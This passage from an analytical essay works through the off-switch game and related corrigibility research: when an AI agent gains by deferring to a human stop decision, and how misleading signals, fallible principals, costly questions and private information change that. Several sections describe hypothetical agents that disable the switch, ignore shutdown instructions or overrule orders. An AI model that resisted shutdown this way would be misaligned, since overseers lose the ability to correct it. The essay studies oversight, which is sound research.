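$$\sum_{e}p(e)\,\max_{f}E[f\mid e]\;\ge\;\max_{f}E[f]$$

The left side is the expected value of learning the news and then choosing the best action in light of it, and the right side is the expected value of choosing now. *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (Bradley and Steele 2016) gives the idea behind the proof, which is that an average of maximums is always at least as high as the maximum average. The file example shows why.

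| | Files are junk (0.8) | Principal needs one (0.2) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 10 | −20 | 4 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Better of the two | 10 | 0 | 8 |

An agent that decides now must pick one row for both columns, so the best average it can get is 4. An agent that first learns which column it is in can pick the better entry in that column, for an average of 8. The difference is 4, which equals Δ. So with a rational principal, the switch is worth exactly as much as a free and reliable answer about whether the action is good.

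"Free" means that learning uses up nothing the principal values and changes neither the options nor what they are worth. If answering the agent's question took time that the principal valued at 5, deferring would be worth only 3, and the agent should delete the files without asking. Neth mentions that the assumption could also fail if Rob's proposal changed what Alice wants, because Rob might then have an incentive to steer her towards preferences that are easier to satisfy.

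The value of deferring also depends on what the agent could learn by other means. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game the human's decision is the only source of information about U. Suppose the file-deleting agent could learn which files the principal needs by reading the principal's notes, without losing any value by doing so. It could then disable the switch, read the notes and delete only the junk, which would be worth 8, the same as deferring. The agent would therefore have no positive reason to leave the switch alone.

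### Agents that do not value learning

Neth's first objection is that an AI agent may not value learning in the way Good's theorem describes. The theorem applies to agents that maximize expected utility and are certain to update by conditionalization, which means that after learning something, they adopt the probabilities they previously assigned on the supposition that it was true. An agent can fail to meet either requirement.

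The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory is an alternative to expected utility. One way to calculate expected utility is to start with the utility of the worst outcome and add each possible improvement, multiplied by the probability of doing at least that well. Buchak's theory first applies a risk function to these probabilities. If the function squares them, for instance, a 50% chance of an improvement counts as only 25%, so the worst case matters more.

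Ye, in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, gives a case in which an agent that squares its probabilities turns down free evidence. It must choose between two lotteries:

| | State 1 (1/6) | State 2 (1/3) | State 3 (1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Lottery B | −1 | 4 | 0 |

If the agent chooses now, it scores A at about 0.28 and B at about 0.14, so it picks A. It could instead find out for free whether state 3 holds before choosing. Both lotteries pay nothing in state 3. If the agent learns that state 3 doesn't hold, its scores become about 1.11 for A and 1.22 for B, so it would switch to B. Looking first therefore gives the same payoffs as choosing B, which the agent currently scores lower than A, so it prefers not to look.

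Agents without precise probabilities can behave in a similar way. In an example from Bradley and Steele, ten black and ten white marbles are split between two urns, ten to each, but nobody knows how the colors are divided. A coin toss selects an urn, a marble is drawn from it, and a bet on black wins 3 or loses 1. Before the toss, the chance of black is exactly one half, so the bet is worth 1. Once the agent knows which urn was selected, the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 1, so the bet could be worth anything from −1 to 3. The gamma-maximin rule picks the option whose lowest possible expected value is highest, so an agent following it would then decline the bet and get nothing. Foreseeing this, the agent would pay almost 1 not to learn which urn was selected. Bradley and Steele prefer a more permissive rule, under which an agent may pay to avoid free evidence but never has to.

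These rules matter in practice. Neth argues that many people are sensitive to risk and ambiguity and might want their AI agents to be too.

The second requirement can fail even for an agent that maximizes expected utility, if it doubts that it will respond sensibly to what it learns. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, imagines Ann, who can bet on the second of two flips of a coin with an unknown bias. A cautious bet wins or loses 1, and a reckless one wins 2 or loses 10. If she saw the first flip, the second would have a two-thirds chance of matching it, so the cautious bet would be worth 1/3. But Ann thinks she might read too much into the first flip and place the reckless bet, which by her present estimate is worth −2. If the probability of that mistake is more than 1/7, she does better not to look.

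Ann avoids the information only because she isn't certain she will respond to it correctly, though she may in fact always do so. Neth thinks an advanced AI agent would have good reason for the same doubt. Exact conditionalization is computationally intractable in general, so real agents could at best approximate it. Any physical system can also malfunction, and a sufficiently advanced agent would probably know this about itself.

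The examples about risk and ambiguity don't carry over directly to the off-switch theorem. Deferring to a rational human is at least as good as acting and at least as good as switching off, whatever U turns out to be. Risk-weighted utility and gamma-maximin both rank an option at least as high as any alternative that it equals or beats in every case, so agents that follow these rules would still be willing to defer. The rules could make an agent unwilling to defer only if the human's decision were imperfect evidence about U, or if the choice were more complicated than whether to go ahead.

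Ann's kind of doubt can matter even with a rational human, but only if the agent carries out the human's decision itself. In the second hotel example, asking is worth 0.5 more than booking at once. If Rob thinks there is more than about a 1.2% chance that it would later mishandle Alice's approval and fail to book, it does better to book without asking. If the hotel's website makes the booking when Alice clicks "approve" and drops it when she clicks "reject", Rob's later reasoning makes no difference. Neth likewise notes that the objection depends on whether Alice's choice takes effect automatically.

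Ye offers a more general remedy, on which more evidence never hurts an agent that is certain to follow whichever available plan looked best beforehand, for example because a commitment device holds it to the plan. An enforced stop is such a device, since it takes effect whether or not the agent judges it wise. *Don't Look Now*, by Ahmed and Salow, would replace "look before you leap" with the advice to make one's act depend on the answer to a question, and an enforced stop fits that advice too.

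### Signals that mislead

Neth's second objection is that Rob may not be certain he will learn what Alice really prefers. A noisy connection might turn her "yes" into a "no", or she might be lying, deceiving herself or giving a misleading answer for strategic reasons. This objection applies even to an agent that satisfies every assumption of Good's theorem.

Suppose Alice's answer is misleading with probability ε, whichever way her preference goes. In the second hotel example, Rob is 90% sure that she would like the hotel. The bookings she would like are worth 45 on average, and the others −5. Asking is then worth

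$$0.9(1-\varepsilon)\times 45-0.1\,\varepsilon\times 5=40.5-41\varepsilon$$

Booking at once is worth 40, so Rob should book without asking if ε is greater than about 1.2%.

This is consistent with Good's theorem, because Rob loses by giving up the power to overrule Alice, not by learning her answer. If ε is 2%, deferring to her is worth about 39.7. If Rob could hear her answer and still do as it liked, it would book regardless of what she said, and that option would be worth 40. In the original game, the human is rational and her answers are always accurate, so the agent never has a reason to overrule her, and deferring is worth as much as hearing her answer and staying free to act.

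How much error is acceptable when deferring depends on the stakes. These are the average gain from good actions and the average loss from bad ones, each multiplied by the probability of that kind of action. Deferring is worthwhile as long as ε is less than the smaller of these two amounts divided by their sum.

| Example | Acting at once | Deferring to a rational human | Δ | Highest ε at which deferring pays |
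|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting files | 4 | 8 | 4 | 33% |
| Hotel worth −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 8 | 31% |
| Hotel worth −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 0.5 | 1.2% |

In the first two examples, the agent should still ask even if the principal would give the wrong answer almost a third of the time. In the third, a small error rate is enough to make asking not worthwhile, because the agent had so little to gain from it. Neth can construct such a case for any error rate above zero by making Rob confident enough, so the theorem's guarantee no longer holds once the agent allows for any chance of a misleading answer.

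Designers could try to prevent this by building an agent that never considers that an answer might be misleading. Neth doubts that this is always feasible and thinks it would be a bad idea anyway. Many tasks require an accurate picture of human psychology, and an agent that assumed people never misrepresent what they want would be hopeless at a game like Diplomacy.

Neth agrees that Rob is right not to ask if Alice's answers are unreliable enough, as long as Rob's prior, meaning the probabilities it starts with, is reasonable. Then Rob skips the question only when Alice would lose by being asked, and the switch was worth little to her anyway. But suppose Rob believes the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to her, while a well-informed judge would say between −40 and 60. If 2% of her answers are misleading, Rob books without asking. By the judge's probabilities, booking this way is worth 10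 to Alice, and asking would have been worth about 17.5.

The off-switch game appealed to people because an objective that captures human preferences is so hard to specify, and a robot that always defers would not need exactly the right one. But once signals can mislead, whether the robot defers depends on its prior. Neth considers this the real difficulty, and presumes that a correct prior over human preferences is as hard to specify as a correct objective.

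Neth sees no good reason to be confident that agents would defer in nearly all cases, since people often misrepresent their preferences, and a single failure to defer could be irreversible. In an example borrowed from Russell, an agent has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the agent is confident enough that people would accept this, and doubtful enough about their answers, it goes ahead without asking, and switching it off afterwards would not undo the change.

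## Allowing for a principal who makes mistakes

Once 2% of Alice's answers might mislead Rob, it had little reason to ask her about the hotel. Principals can also make mistakes themselves, such as misreading a proposal, approving it without looking, or stopping something they wanted. An off switch is worth less with such a principal than with a rational one. How much less depends on the kind of mistakes and on how sure the agent was to begin with.

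### How many mistakes are too many

In the file example, deleting the folder is worth 10 with probability 0.8 and −20 otherwise. If the principal makes the wrong decision with probability e, whichever kind of folder it is, deferring is worth

$$0.8(1-e)\times 10-0.2\,e\times 20=8-12e$$

Deleting at once is worth 4, so deferring is better if e is below one third, the same limit as for misleading answers.

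Suppose the agent has good evidence about the folder and is 99% sure that it is junk. Deleting at once is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so the tolerable error rate falls to about 2%. The principal's judgment has not changed, but in a hundred such proposals the principal can now prevent only one bad deletion and might mistakenly block any of 99 good ones.

People rarely make both kinds of mistake equally often. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* allows for this and reduces the robot's choice to five numbers: the probability p that the action is good, the average gain g if it is good, the average loss l if it is bad, the probability f that the human stops a good action, and the probability m that the human lets a bad one through. Acting at once is better than deferring if

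$$p\,f\,g>(1-p)(1-m)\,l$$

The left side is what mistaken stops cost, and the right side is what correct stops save. (The condition printed in the paper has an error in its first term that would make it impossible to satisfy.) In the file example it becomes 8f > 4(1 − m), which gives very different results for different principals:

| Principal | Good deletions stopped | Bad deletions let through | Value of deferring | Δ |
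|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never makes a mistake | 0% | 0% | 8 | 4 |
| Wrong one time in four | 25% | 25% | 5 | 1 |
| Approves nearly everything | 0% | 90% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Stops at the slightest doubt | 60% | 0% | 3.2 | −0.8 |

A principal who approves nearly everything does no harm here and occasionally prevents a loss. The nervous principal catches every bad deletion but stops so many good ones that the agent would do better without asking.

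The paper gets its five numbers by modeling a fallible human as a rational player who has, by chance, either the right utility function or its exact opposite. As *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* objects, it is counterintuitive to assume that a human tries to minimize their own utility. But the assumption doesn't affect the arithmetic, because choosing wrongly between two options means choosing the worse one.

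The averages are a bigger problem. Suppose half of the good deletions are worth 1 and half are worth 19, and the principal wrongly stops 20% of them, all from the half worth 1. Multiplying the error rate by the average gain of 10 would overstate the loss from these mistakes tenfold. The five numbers are enough only if mistakes are as common on important actions as on trivial ones, or if the error rates are weighted by the importance of each action.

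### People who take more care when more is at stake

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a human who makes most of their mistakes when little is at stake. The probability that this human lets an action of value U proceed is

$$\pi(U)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}}$$

The number β measures how error-prone the human is. At 0 the human is rational, and as β grows, the decision approaches a coin toss. If β is 10, the human wrongly stops a deletion worth 10 about 27% of the time, allows one worth −20 about 12% of the time, and almost never allows one worth −100.

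Their second theorem gives the value of deference when the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,E[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\Pr(C)$$

C stands for a correction, meaning that the human overrides what the robot would have done on its own. If μ is positive, the robot would have acted, so a correction is a stop. If μ is negative, a correction is an approval. The term |μ|Pr(C) is the value that corrections would lose on average if they were unrelated to the action's value. The other term is the value gained because they are related to it. Here π′ is the slope of the human's curve, or how much more likely the human is to approve an action when its value rises slightly. The variance σ² multiplies this slope because the human's judgement is more useful when the robot has more to learn. If people were on average more likely to stop better actions,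 the slope would be negative and deferring could never help.

The formula follows from E[πU] = μE[π] + σ²E[π′], a standard identity for normal distributions. Subtracting the value of the robot's best alternative, max(μ, 0), gives the two terms of the theorem.

Suppose μ is 10 and β is 5. If σ is also 10, both terms are about 2.25, so Δ is zero and the human's mistakes cancel the whole benefit of the switch. If σ is 20, the terms are about 6.57 and 3.24, and Δ is about 3.3, not far below the 4 it would be with a rational human.

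For a human who follows this curve, the break-even point has a simple form. Deferring pays exactly when

$$\beta<\frac{\sigma^2}{2|\mu|}$$

At the boundary, for actions of any given size, the human loses as much by wrongly overriding the robot as they save by rightly overriding it. The β the robot should tolerate therefore quadruples when its uncertainty doubles, and halves when the average value of its action doubles.

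Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the low end with a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. They consider it irresponsible to offer such a young passenger a way to switch the car off. The right action for the car is very clear, so σ is small, and a toddler would struggle to understand a problem with the driving, let alone respond to it well. If μ is 10 and σ is 1, the break-even β is 0.05. The car should then defer only to someone who would wrongly stop an action worth just 0.1 at most about 12% of the time.

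The example is a good reason to keep the switch away from the toddler, but not to build a car without one. The car's principal is presumably a parent, who has a much lower β and could hold the switch at a distance. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues limit the argument to people with little capacity to reason about the decision, and say it would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

### Confidence that does not match the evidence

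An agent that is less confident than its evidence warrants already loses value by choosing its proposals badly. If the principal makes mistakes, the agent loses more value because it also asks questions it would do better not to ask.

Suppose the evidence justifies 99% confidence that a folder is junk, but the designer has made the agent only 80% confident, and the principal is wrong 5% of the time. The agent defers, which is worth about 9.4, while deleting at once would have been worth 9.7. Now suppose the evidence justifies 80% confidence but the agent is 99% confident. It deletes at once, which is worth 4, while deferring would have been worth 7.4. Excess doubt therefore loses 0.3 and excess confidence loses 3.4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn designers against both, but if a designer can't get the agent's confidence exactly right, too little is better than too much in this example.

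Some ways of building an agent leave it with no doubt at all. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, the robot doesn't start with a ready-made belief about the human's utility. The human first sends a message consisting of choices between pairs of options, and the robot fits a statistical model to them. The robot then acts, does nothing or defers. Its best choice depends on whether the human makes mistakes and whether the robot is still uncertain:

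| | Robot is certain | Robot is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Human is rational | Deferring ties with the best alternative | Deferring is best |
| Human makes mistakes | Deferring is never best | Deferring may be best |

If the human can make mistakes, a robot will defer only if it is uncertain about the human's utility function. The paper tested this in 1,000 simulations, each with a new utility function and 30 noisy choices. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of the utility function never deferred. Three others that tracked their uncertainty did defer, and they made similar decisions even though some used much cruder calculations than others. A rough estimate of uncertainty was therefore enough to preserve the incentive to defer.

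### Whether robots should obey every order

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines how a robot should respond to orders of any kind, including orders to stop, when the principal sometimes gives the wrong one.

In each round of their model, the human orders one of several actions, and the robot either carries it out or does something else. Each action has numerical features, much as a train journey has a price and a duration. The human's preferences give each feature a weight, and an action's value is the weighted sum of its features. Only the human knows the weights. The better an action is, the more likely the human is to order it, and β again sets how often the human makes a mistake.

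A blindly obedient robot carries out every order. Milli and colleagues compare it with a robot that estimates the weights from all the orders it has received, and then picks the action that is best by its estimate. Researchers call this kind of estimation inverse reinforcement learning. Two quantities describe how such a robot behaves:

- Its obedience is the probability that it does what the human ordered.
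- Its autonomy advantage is the average value of what it does, minus the average value of what the human ordered.

A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero, so a robot can do better than its orders only by sometimes disobeying them. Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot acts on the average of the weights that might be correct, given the orders so far, and that it never does worse on average than the obedient one. They also prove that this robot obeys every order if and only if the human is rational. A rational human always orders the action that is best by the true weights, so the robot can't improve on the order. A fallible human's orders also gradually reveal the weights, and once the robot knows them, it can recognize a mistaken order.

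In the simulations, the human chose among 10 actions with 10 features each, and β was 2. The robot used maximum likelihood, a simpler estimate than the ideal one, which picks the weights that make the orders so far most probable. It outperformed an obedient robot, and its advantage eventually reached the highest possible level. Its obedience fell as it learned, until it followed an order only when the ordered action was the best one. More erratic humans left more room for improvement in the long run, but the robot took longer to learn from them.

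The simpler estimate has two useful properties. The robot follows the human's first order as long as some set of weights would make that order the best choice, whereas the ideal robot may start with beliefs that outweigh a single order. The robot also doesn't need to know β, which represents how error-prone the human is. A wrong β scales all of the estimated weights by the same factor, so the ranking of actions doesn't change. A wrong β can mislead the ideal robot, because it uses β to decide how far to trust an order over its initial beliefs.

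### When the robot's model has the wrong features

Milli and colleagues then gave the robot a model with either fewer or more features than the human cared about. A robot with missing features disobeyed more than it should have, and its advantage could become negative, meaning the human would have been better off with a robot that always obeyed. A robot with extra features obeyed more than it would have with the right model, but it eventually reached the highest possible advantage.

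Missing features are worse than irrelevant ones. Suppose a train traveller avoids one route because it makes them sick, but the robot knows only about prices and durations. Each time the traveller orders the slower, more expensive train, the robot treats the order as a mistake and books the one that makes them sick. A robot that also tracks the route can learn the real reason. If it tracks seat color too, it has one more possible explanation for an odd order, but further orders will show that the color doesn't matter.

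A robot can partly check its model for missing features. If the model has the right features, a maximum-likelihood robot should almost always agree with an order when it considers that order alone. Milli and colleagues had the robot obey its first ten orders and count how often it would have agreed with each one, considered alone. If the share was well below one, the robot kept obeying. Otherwise, it began to act on its estimates. This robot did better than the original when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't.

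These results come from simulated humans who make the kind of mistakes the robot expects, and Milli and colleagues acknowledge that real people do not. They recommend building robots that decide intelligently when to obey, but having them err on the side of obedience in the meantime.

### Why a stop is not just another order

Suppose a coffee machine learns that its owner ordered coffee by mistake and brings tea instead. It has disobeyed an order, but it may still stop on request. An argument for disobeying some orders is therefore not by itself an argument for resisting shutdown.

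Stopping has no special status in the mathematics, and an agent that is confident enough in a good model would sometimes do better by overruling a mistaken stop. Below that level of confidence, the freedom to overrule has no value. Suppose the principal in the file example is wrong 10% of the time and tells the agent not to delete the folder. Before the agent asked, there was an 8% chance that the folder would be junk and the principal would stop the deletion anyway, and an 18% chance that the principal would stop it correctly. Deleting after a stop is therefore worth about −10.8 on average, so an agent that was free to overrule the principal would still obey. The freedom becomes useful only if the error rate e is above one third, the point at which deferring is no longer beneficial.

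This is consistent with the theorem that the best robot always obeys only if the human is rational. Milli and colleagues' robot receives orders without end and eventually learns the human's preferences exactly, so even rare mistakes become worth correcting. Similarly, if the file agent learned enough to be 99% sure of its deletions, it would have reason to overrule a principal who was wrong 10% of the time. So a conflict can appear as the agent learns, even if there was none when it was new.

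Three differences make the argument weaker for stops than for orders. To give the best order, a person must compare all of the available actions, but to stop an agent they only need to see that what it is doing is worse than doing nothing. *The Oversight Game* describes an experiment in which an agent's trained route across a grid ran through lava added after training. The simulated human knew nothing about the agent's goal, so it could not have given useful orders, and when it intervened it picked at random among the moves that avoided the lava. The agent learned to ask for help near the lava and the human learned to step in there, and together they reached the goal without touching the lava.

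In Milli and colleagues' simplified model, each round is also independent of the last, so a robot that wrongly disobeys loses some value in that round and receives a new order in the next. But an agent that wrongly refuses to stop may do irreparable damage or leave the principal with no further chance to stop it.

Features missing from the robot's model also matter more for stops than for orders. They make the robot disobey when it shouldn't, and a principal most needs a stop button when the model leaves out something that matters. The advice to err on the side of obedience therefore applies more strongly to stops.

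*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proposes a formal way to treat shutdown instructions separately. The agent first ranks its options by whether they comply with the shutdown instruction, and only then by how well they do the task, so no amount of task value can outweigh an instruction to shut down. Such an agent could correct a mistaken coffee order and still obey a mistaken shutdown instruction, however much obeying it harms the principal.

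### What asking costs over many rounds

Even a principal who never makes a mistake has limited time. If answering a question takes time worth c to the principal, the value of deference in the file example is Δ = 4 − 12e − c. With an error rate e of 10%, asking is worthwhile as long as c is less than 2.8. If the agent is 99% sure, Δ is 0.2 − 10.1e − c, so asking isn't worthwhile when c is more than 0.2, even if the answer is always right.

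Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, examine this cost along with two other assumptions of the off-switch game. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider family of games in which a robot learns what a human wants while helping them. In their version of the game, the human can't force the robot to shut off, so the robot shuts off only if it estimates that doing so is best.

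Freedman and Gleave first examine the assumption that the game lasts one round. Suppose it lasts 100 rounds, the robot could take either of two actions, and the human responds to the first proposal by telling it to shut off. The robot concludes that the first action is bad. It still has 99 rounds in which the second action might turn out to be good, so it ignores the instruction, does nothing for the rest of the round and then proposes the second action. Freedman and Gleave fix this by giving the human a third answer, "wait", which rejects the proposal without ending the game. If the human tells the robot to shut off instead, the robot can infer that nothing else it might propose is worth staying on for.

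That inference again assumes a rational human. Over many rounds, the human may have to judge long plans with many branches, and Freedman and Gleave expect people to make more mistakes as plans get longer. The robot would then have more and more reason to disregard an instruction to stop. The human could instead approve single steps, which are easier to judge, but the number of questions would then grow with the length of the task. Freedman and Gleave imagine an assistant that asks whether it should shut off before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a couch cushion. It would never do anything its owner disliked, but it would be practically useless.

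A reader who replied to Freedman and Gleave's post doubted that small steps are always easier to judge, since nobody asked to approve the individual bits an AI sends over the internet could understand what they will do. The reader also thought that human mistakes do little damage if the robot knows exactly how people go wrong, and that the real danger is a robot that models those mistakes wrongly. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) had already shown that programmers' errors can remove a robot's incentive to follow shutdown commands.

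Freedman and Gleave also separate acting without asking from disabling the off switch, which the original game combines. A robot that is fairly sure of an action may take it without asking and still shut off when told to. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* counts any decision not to defer as disabling the switch. It therefore concludes that a robot that is certain of the human's utility will always disable the switch if messages carry any penalty, even when the human is rational, and it advises people who value their off switch not to penalize messages. But the time a principal spends answering questions is a real loss, whether or not the agent's objective includes it. For minor, reversible actions, an agent that goes ahead without asking and stops on request avoids most of that loss and leaves the principal in control. If an action is instantaneous and irreversible, the agent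 has to ask first because a later stop request would come too late.

### Estimating the stakes, the error rate and the cost

When applying these results to a particular agent, it helps to start with the stakes, because they determine how accurate the other estimates need to be. For each kind of action the agent takes, one can estimate how often it is good, how much it gains when good and how much it loses when bad, all compared with not acting. The agent's record is better evidence for these estimates than its stated confidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly recommends choosing the points at which a human must decide by how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is, and relaxing the requirement as an agent proves reliable.

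The result can depend heavily on the values chosen. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, scored a program that decides which of a coding agent's actions need human approval. The penalty was 50 for letting a catastrophic action through and 1 for bothering the human over a safe one. On a set of 125 mostly difficult actions, sending almost everything to the human gave the lowest penalty. Turan notes that a less extreme ratio would have changed this.

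The next step is to estimate how often the principal stops good actions and how often they let bad ones through. This requires a test that mixes good and bad actions, since a principal who sees only bad ones can't raise a false alarm. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) built such a test for AI models that supervise other AI agents, using 62 failed and 25 successful recorded runs from a simulated online retailer's back office. Before each irreversible step, such as a refund, the supervisor could replace the agent's action with another, but only once per run and without knowing how the run would end. They then restored the state before the replaced action and let the agent continue five times from the supervisor's action and five times from its own. The supervisor's score was the difference in success rates, minus 5 points for the interruption. One could test a human principal in the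 same way.

The test should resemble the principal's real job. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the models that Canale and Soulis tested, was among the best at explaining failures afterwards but the worst of five at preventing them during a run. Asking people how confident they are is no substitute for a test. In the user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who checked an agent's work missed small but important errors. A new interface helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but didn't meaningfully change their accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study in which 36 people supervising a coding agent were confident while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks that weren't designed to reveal them.

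A principal's choices can look like mistakes when they aren't. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proves that people forced to choose between options they can't compare will look irrational, because they may choose differently each time. A test should therefore let the principal answer that neither option is better.

The error rate also depends on how many questions the agent asks. Turan simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes in the first 25 decisions and then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. When the program sent every action to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only 64% of the actions, the figure was 42%. Turan assumed this pattern of fatigue and did not measure it in people, so the best share of actions to send to a real reviewer is unknown.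 But a short test with a fresh reviewer probably underestimates the error rate of someone who answers questions all day.

The burden of asking includes the principal's time and any delay to the work, and it can't be inferred from the agent's accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other needed 29.6%.

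Putting the estimates together takes one line. In the symbols used earlier, with c for the cost of asking,

$$\Delta=\min\big((1-p)(1-m)\,l-p\,f\,g,\;\;p(1-f)\,g-(1-p)\,m\,l\big)-c$$

The first expression compares deferring with acting at once, and the second compares it with doing nothing. Suppose the principal of the file-deleting agent reviews 200 test folders, of which 160 are junk and 40 contain a file they need. They wrongly stop the deletion of 8 junk folders and wrongly approve the deletion of 10 folders they need, so f is 5% and m is 25%. The first expression is then 4 × 0.75 − 8 × 0.05 = 2.6, and the second is 6.6. If a review costs 1, Δ is 1.6. With only 40 bad deletions in the test, the true value of m could easily be 40%, in which case Δ would still be 1.

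A test of this size gives little evidence about a disaster that happens once in thousands of actions. It is easier to calculate how likely the disaster would have to be for asking to be worthwhile. Suppose an agent's actions are almost always good and worth 10, the principal wrongly stops 5% of them, and each question loses 1 unit of value. Asking then loses an average of 1.5 per action. If the disaster would do 20,000 units of harm and the principal would catch it 75% of the time, asking is worthwhile when the disaster's probability is above one in 10,000. If the principal would catch it only 15% of the time, the threshold is one in 2,000.

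## Allowing for what the agent knows and the principal does not

A careful principal can still approve a bad action, or stop a good one, because the agent knows something that they don't. The original off-switch game rules this out because the human knows exactly what the action is worth. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) let the agent and the human each see only part of the situation. As before, the agent can act, switch itself off or defer to the human. Both want the same outcome, there is no penalty for deferring, and the game lasts one round. The human is rational, meaning that they make the best decision their information allows. Even so, the human sometimes does best with an agent that doesn't always defer.

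### A file deletion with two kinds of code

The main example is a different file deletion from the one in earlier calculations. The human's computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only the human knows which. The agent has some code for deleting the files. It is equally likely to be legacy code, which works only on version 1.0, or modern code, which works only on version 2.0, and only the agent knows which. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

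| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

The −5 is for a crashed computer. Legacy code on version 2.0 merely fails to delete the files.

Suppose the agent always defers. A human with version 1.0 expects the code to be worth −1 on average and stops it, while a human with version 2.0 expects 2 and approves. The code runs in two of the four equally likely cases, both on version 2.0, so the average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

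Now suppose the agent runs legacy code without asking and defers only when the code is modern, while the human decides as before when asked. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. Without communication, no other pair of rules for the agent and the human does as well.

The value of deference shows where the gain comes from, if we calculate it separately for each thing the agent might observe. Writing o for the observation,

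$$\Delta(o)=E[\pi U\mid o]-\max(E[U\mid o],\,0)$$

With legacy code, acting is worth 1 on average. Deferring is worth −0.5, because the human stops the code on version 1.0, where it would have worked, and approves it on version 2.0, where it fails. Δ is therefore −1.5. With modern code, acting is worth 0 and deferring is worth 2.5, so Δ is 2.5.

The human reasons correctly throughout, but both of their decisions are wrong when the code is legacy and right when it is modern. Testing this principal on a mix of the two would give an error rate of 50% and hide this pattern. Anyone estimating a real principal's error rates should therefore check whether those rates vary with what the agent knows.

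If the agent can report which code it has, the human approves legacy code on version 1.0 and modern code on version 2.0, and stops the other two combinations. Always deferring then yields (3 + 5)/4 = 2, the highest average the table allows. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the agent has at least as many possible messages as possible observations, it can report everything it sees, and always deferring is then as good as any other rule.

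Likewise, if the human can tell the agent everything they see, the agent never needs to defer. In the example, the human would say which version they have, and the agent would run the code only if the code matched, which also yields 2. Full communication removes the loss from deferring, but in this game an agent that reports and defers does no better than one that listens and decides.

### When one party knows everything the other knows

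Both halves of that result follow from a simpler one. The agent can always defer without loss if the human knows everything relevant that it knows, and it never needs to defer if it knows everything relevant that the human knows. Even without knowing the whole truth, the better-informed party can work out what the other would have decided and why, so letting the other decide can't improve the outcome.

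The original game is a special case in which the human knows their own preferences and the agent has no private information. The file deletion falls between the two extremes because each party knows something the other needs.

Most capable agents will probably fall between them too. An agent that has read a million lines of code, or has sensors where its principal has none, knows a great deal that the principal doesn't. The principal still knows some things about their own plans and wishes, and the off switch is useful only as far as that knowledge bears on the decision.

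### Why better information can reduce deference

Giving a principal more information may help and never does harm if the principal and agent then follow the best rules available to them. But those rules may involve less deferring, so this is not a reliable way to make the agent defer more.

Garber and colleagues show this with three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely kinds of code, which they call A and B:

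| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

Initially, the human sees only the first digit of the version number. If it is 1, running the code is worth −0.75 on average, so the human stops it. If it is 2, the human approves. The agent does best by always deferring, which gives an average payoff of (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

If the human can see the full version number, the code is worth 0.5 on average on version 1.1, so a human who is always asked will approve it there. This is right for code B but wrong for code A. Deferring with code A therefore no longer prevents the loss of 2 on version 1.1, but it still blocks the gain of 1 on version 1.0. The agent now does better to run code A without asking and defer only with code B. This yields 8/6, while always deferring to the better-informed human would yield 7/6.

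So the principal gains from the extra information either way, but gains more if the agent asks less. If the agent could also say which code it had, always deferring would yield 10/6, more than in either case.

Keeping the agent ignorant is no more dependable as a way to make it defer. In another example, an agent offers to fix the bugs in a programmer's code, but its fixes sometimes introduce new ones. An expert loses by accepting help with a few bugs or some bugs but gains with many, while a novice always gains. An agent that can tell all three levels apart defers unless there are many bugs. An agent that can't tell "some" from "many" defers only when there are few, because going ahead is worthwhile on average across the other two cases. The less informed agent defers less often, and the average payoff is lower, at 5/3 instead of 11/6.

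Letting the agent report only part of what it knows can also reduce deference. In the next example, the agent sees one of three things (A1 to A3) and the human sees one of four equally likely things (B1 to B4). Each entry is the payoff if the action goes ahead, multiplied by the probability of what the agent sees. The average payoff is the sum of the entries where the action goes ahead, divided by four.

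| | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 5 | −10 | −1 |
| B2 | −10 | 5 | −1 |
| B3 | −10 | −10 | 1.5 |
| B4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

This table has 1.5 where the original example has 1. With a value of 1, always deferring ties for best when the agent has two messages, which contradicts the paper's proof. Raising the value to 1.5 breaks the tie in the direction the proof requires.

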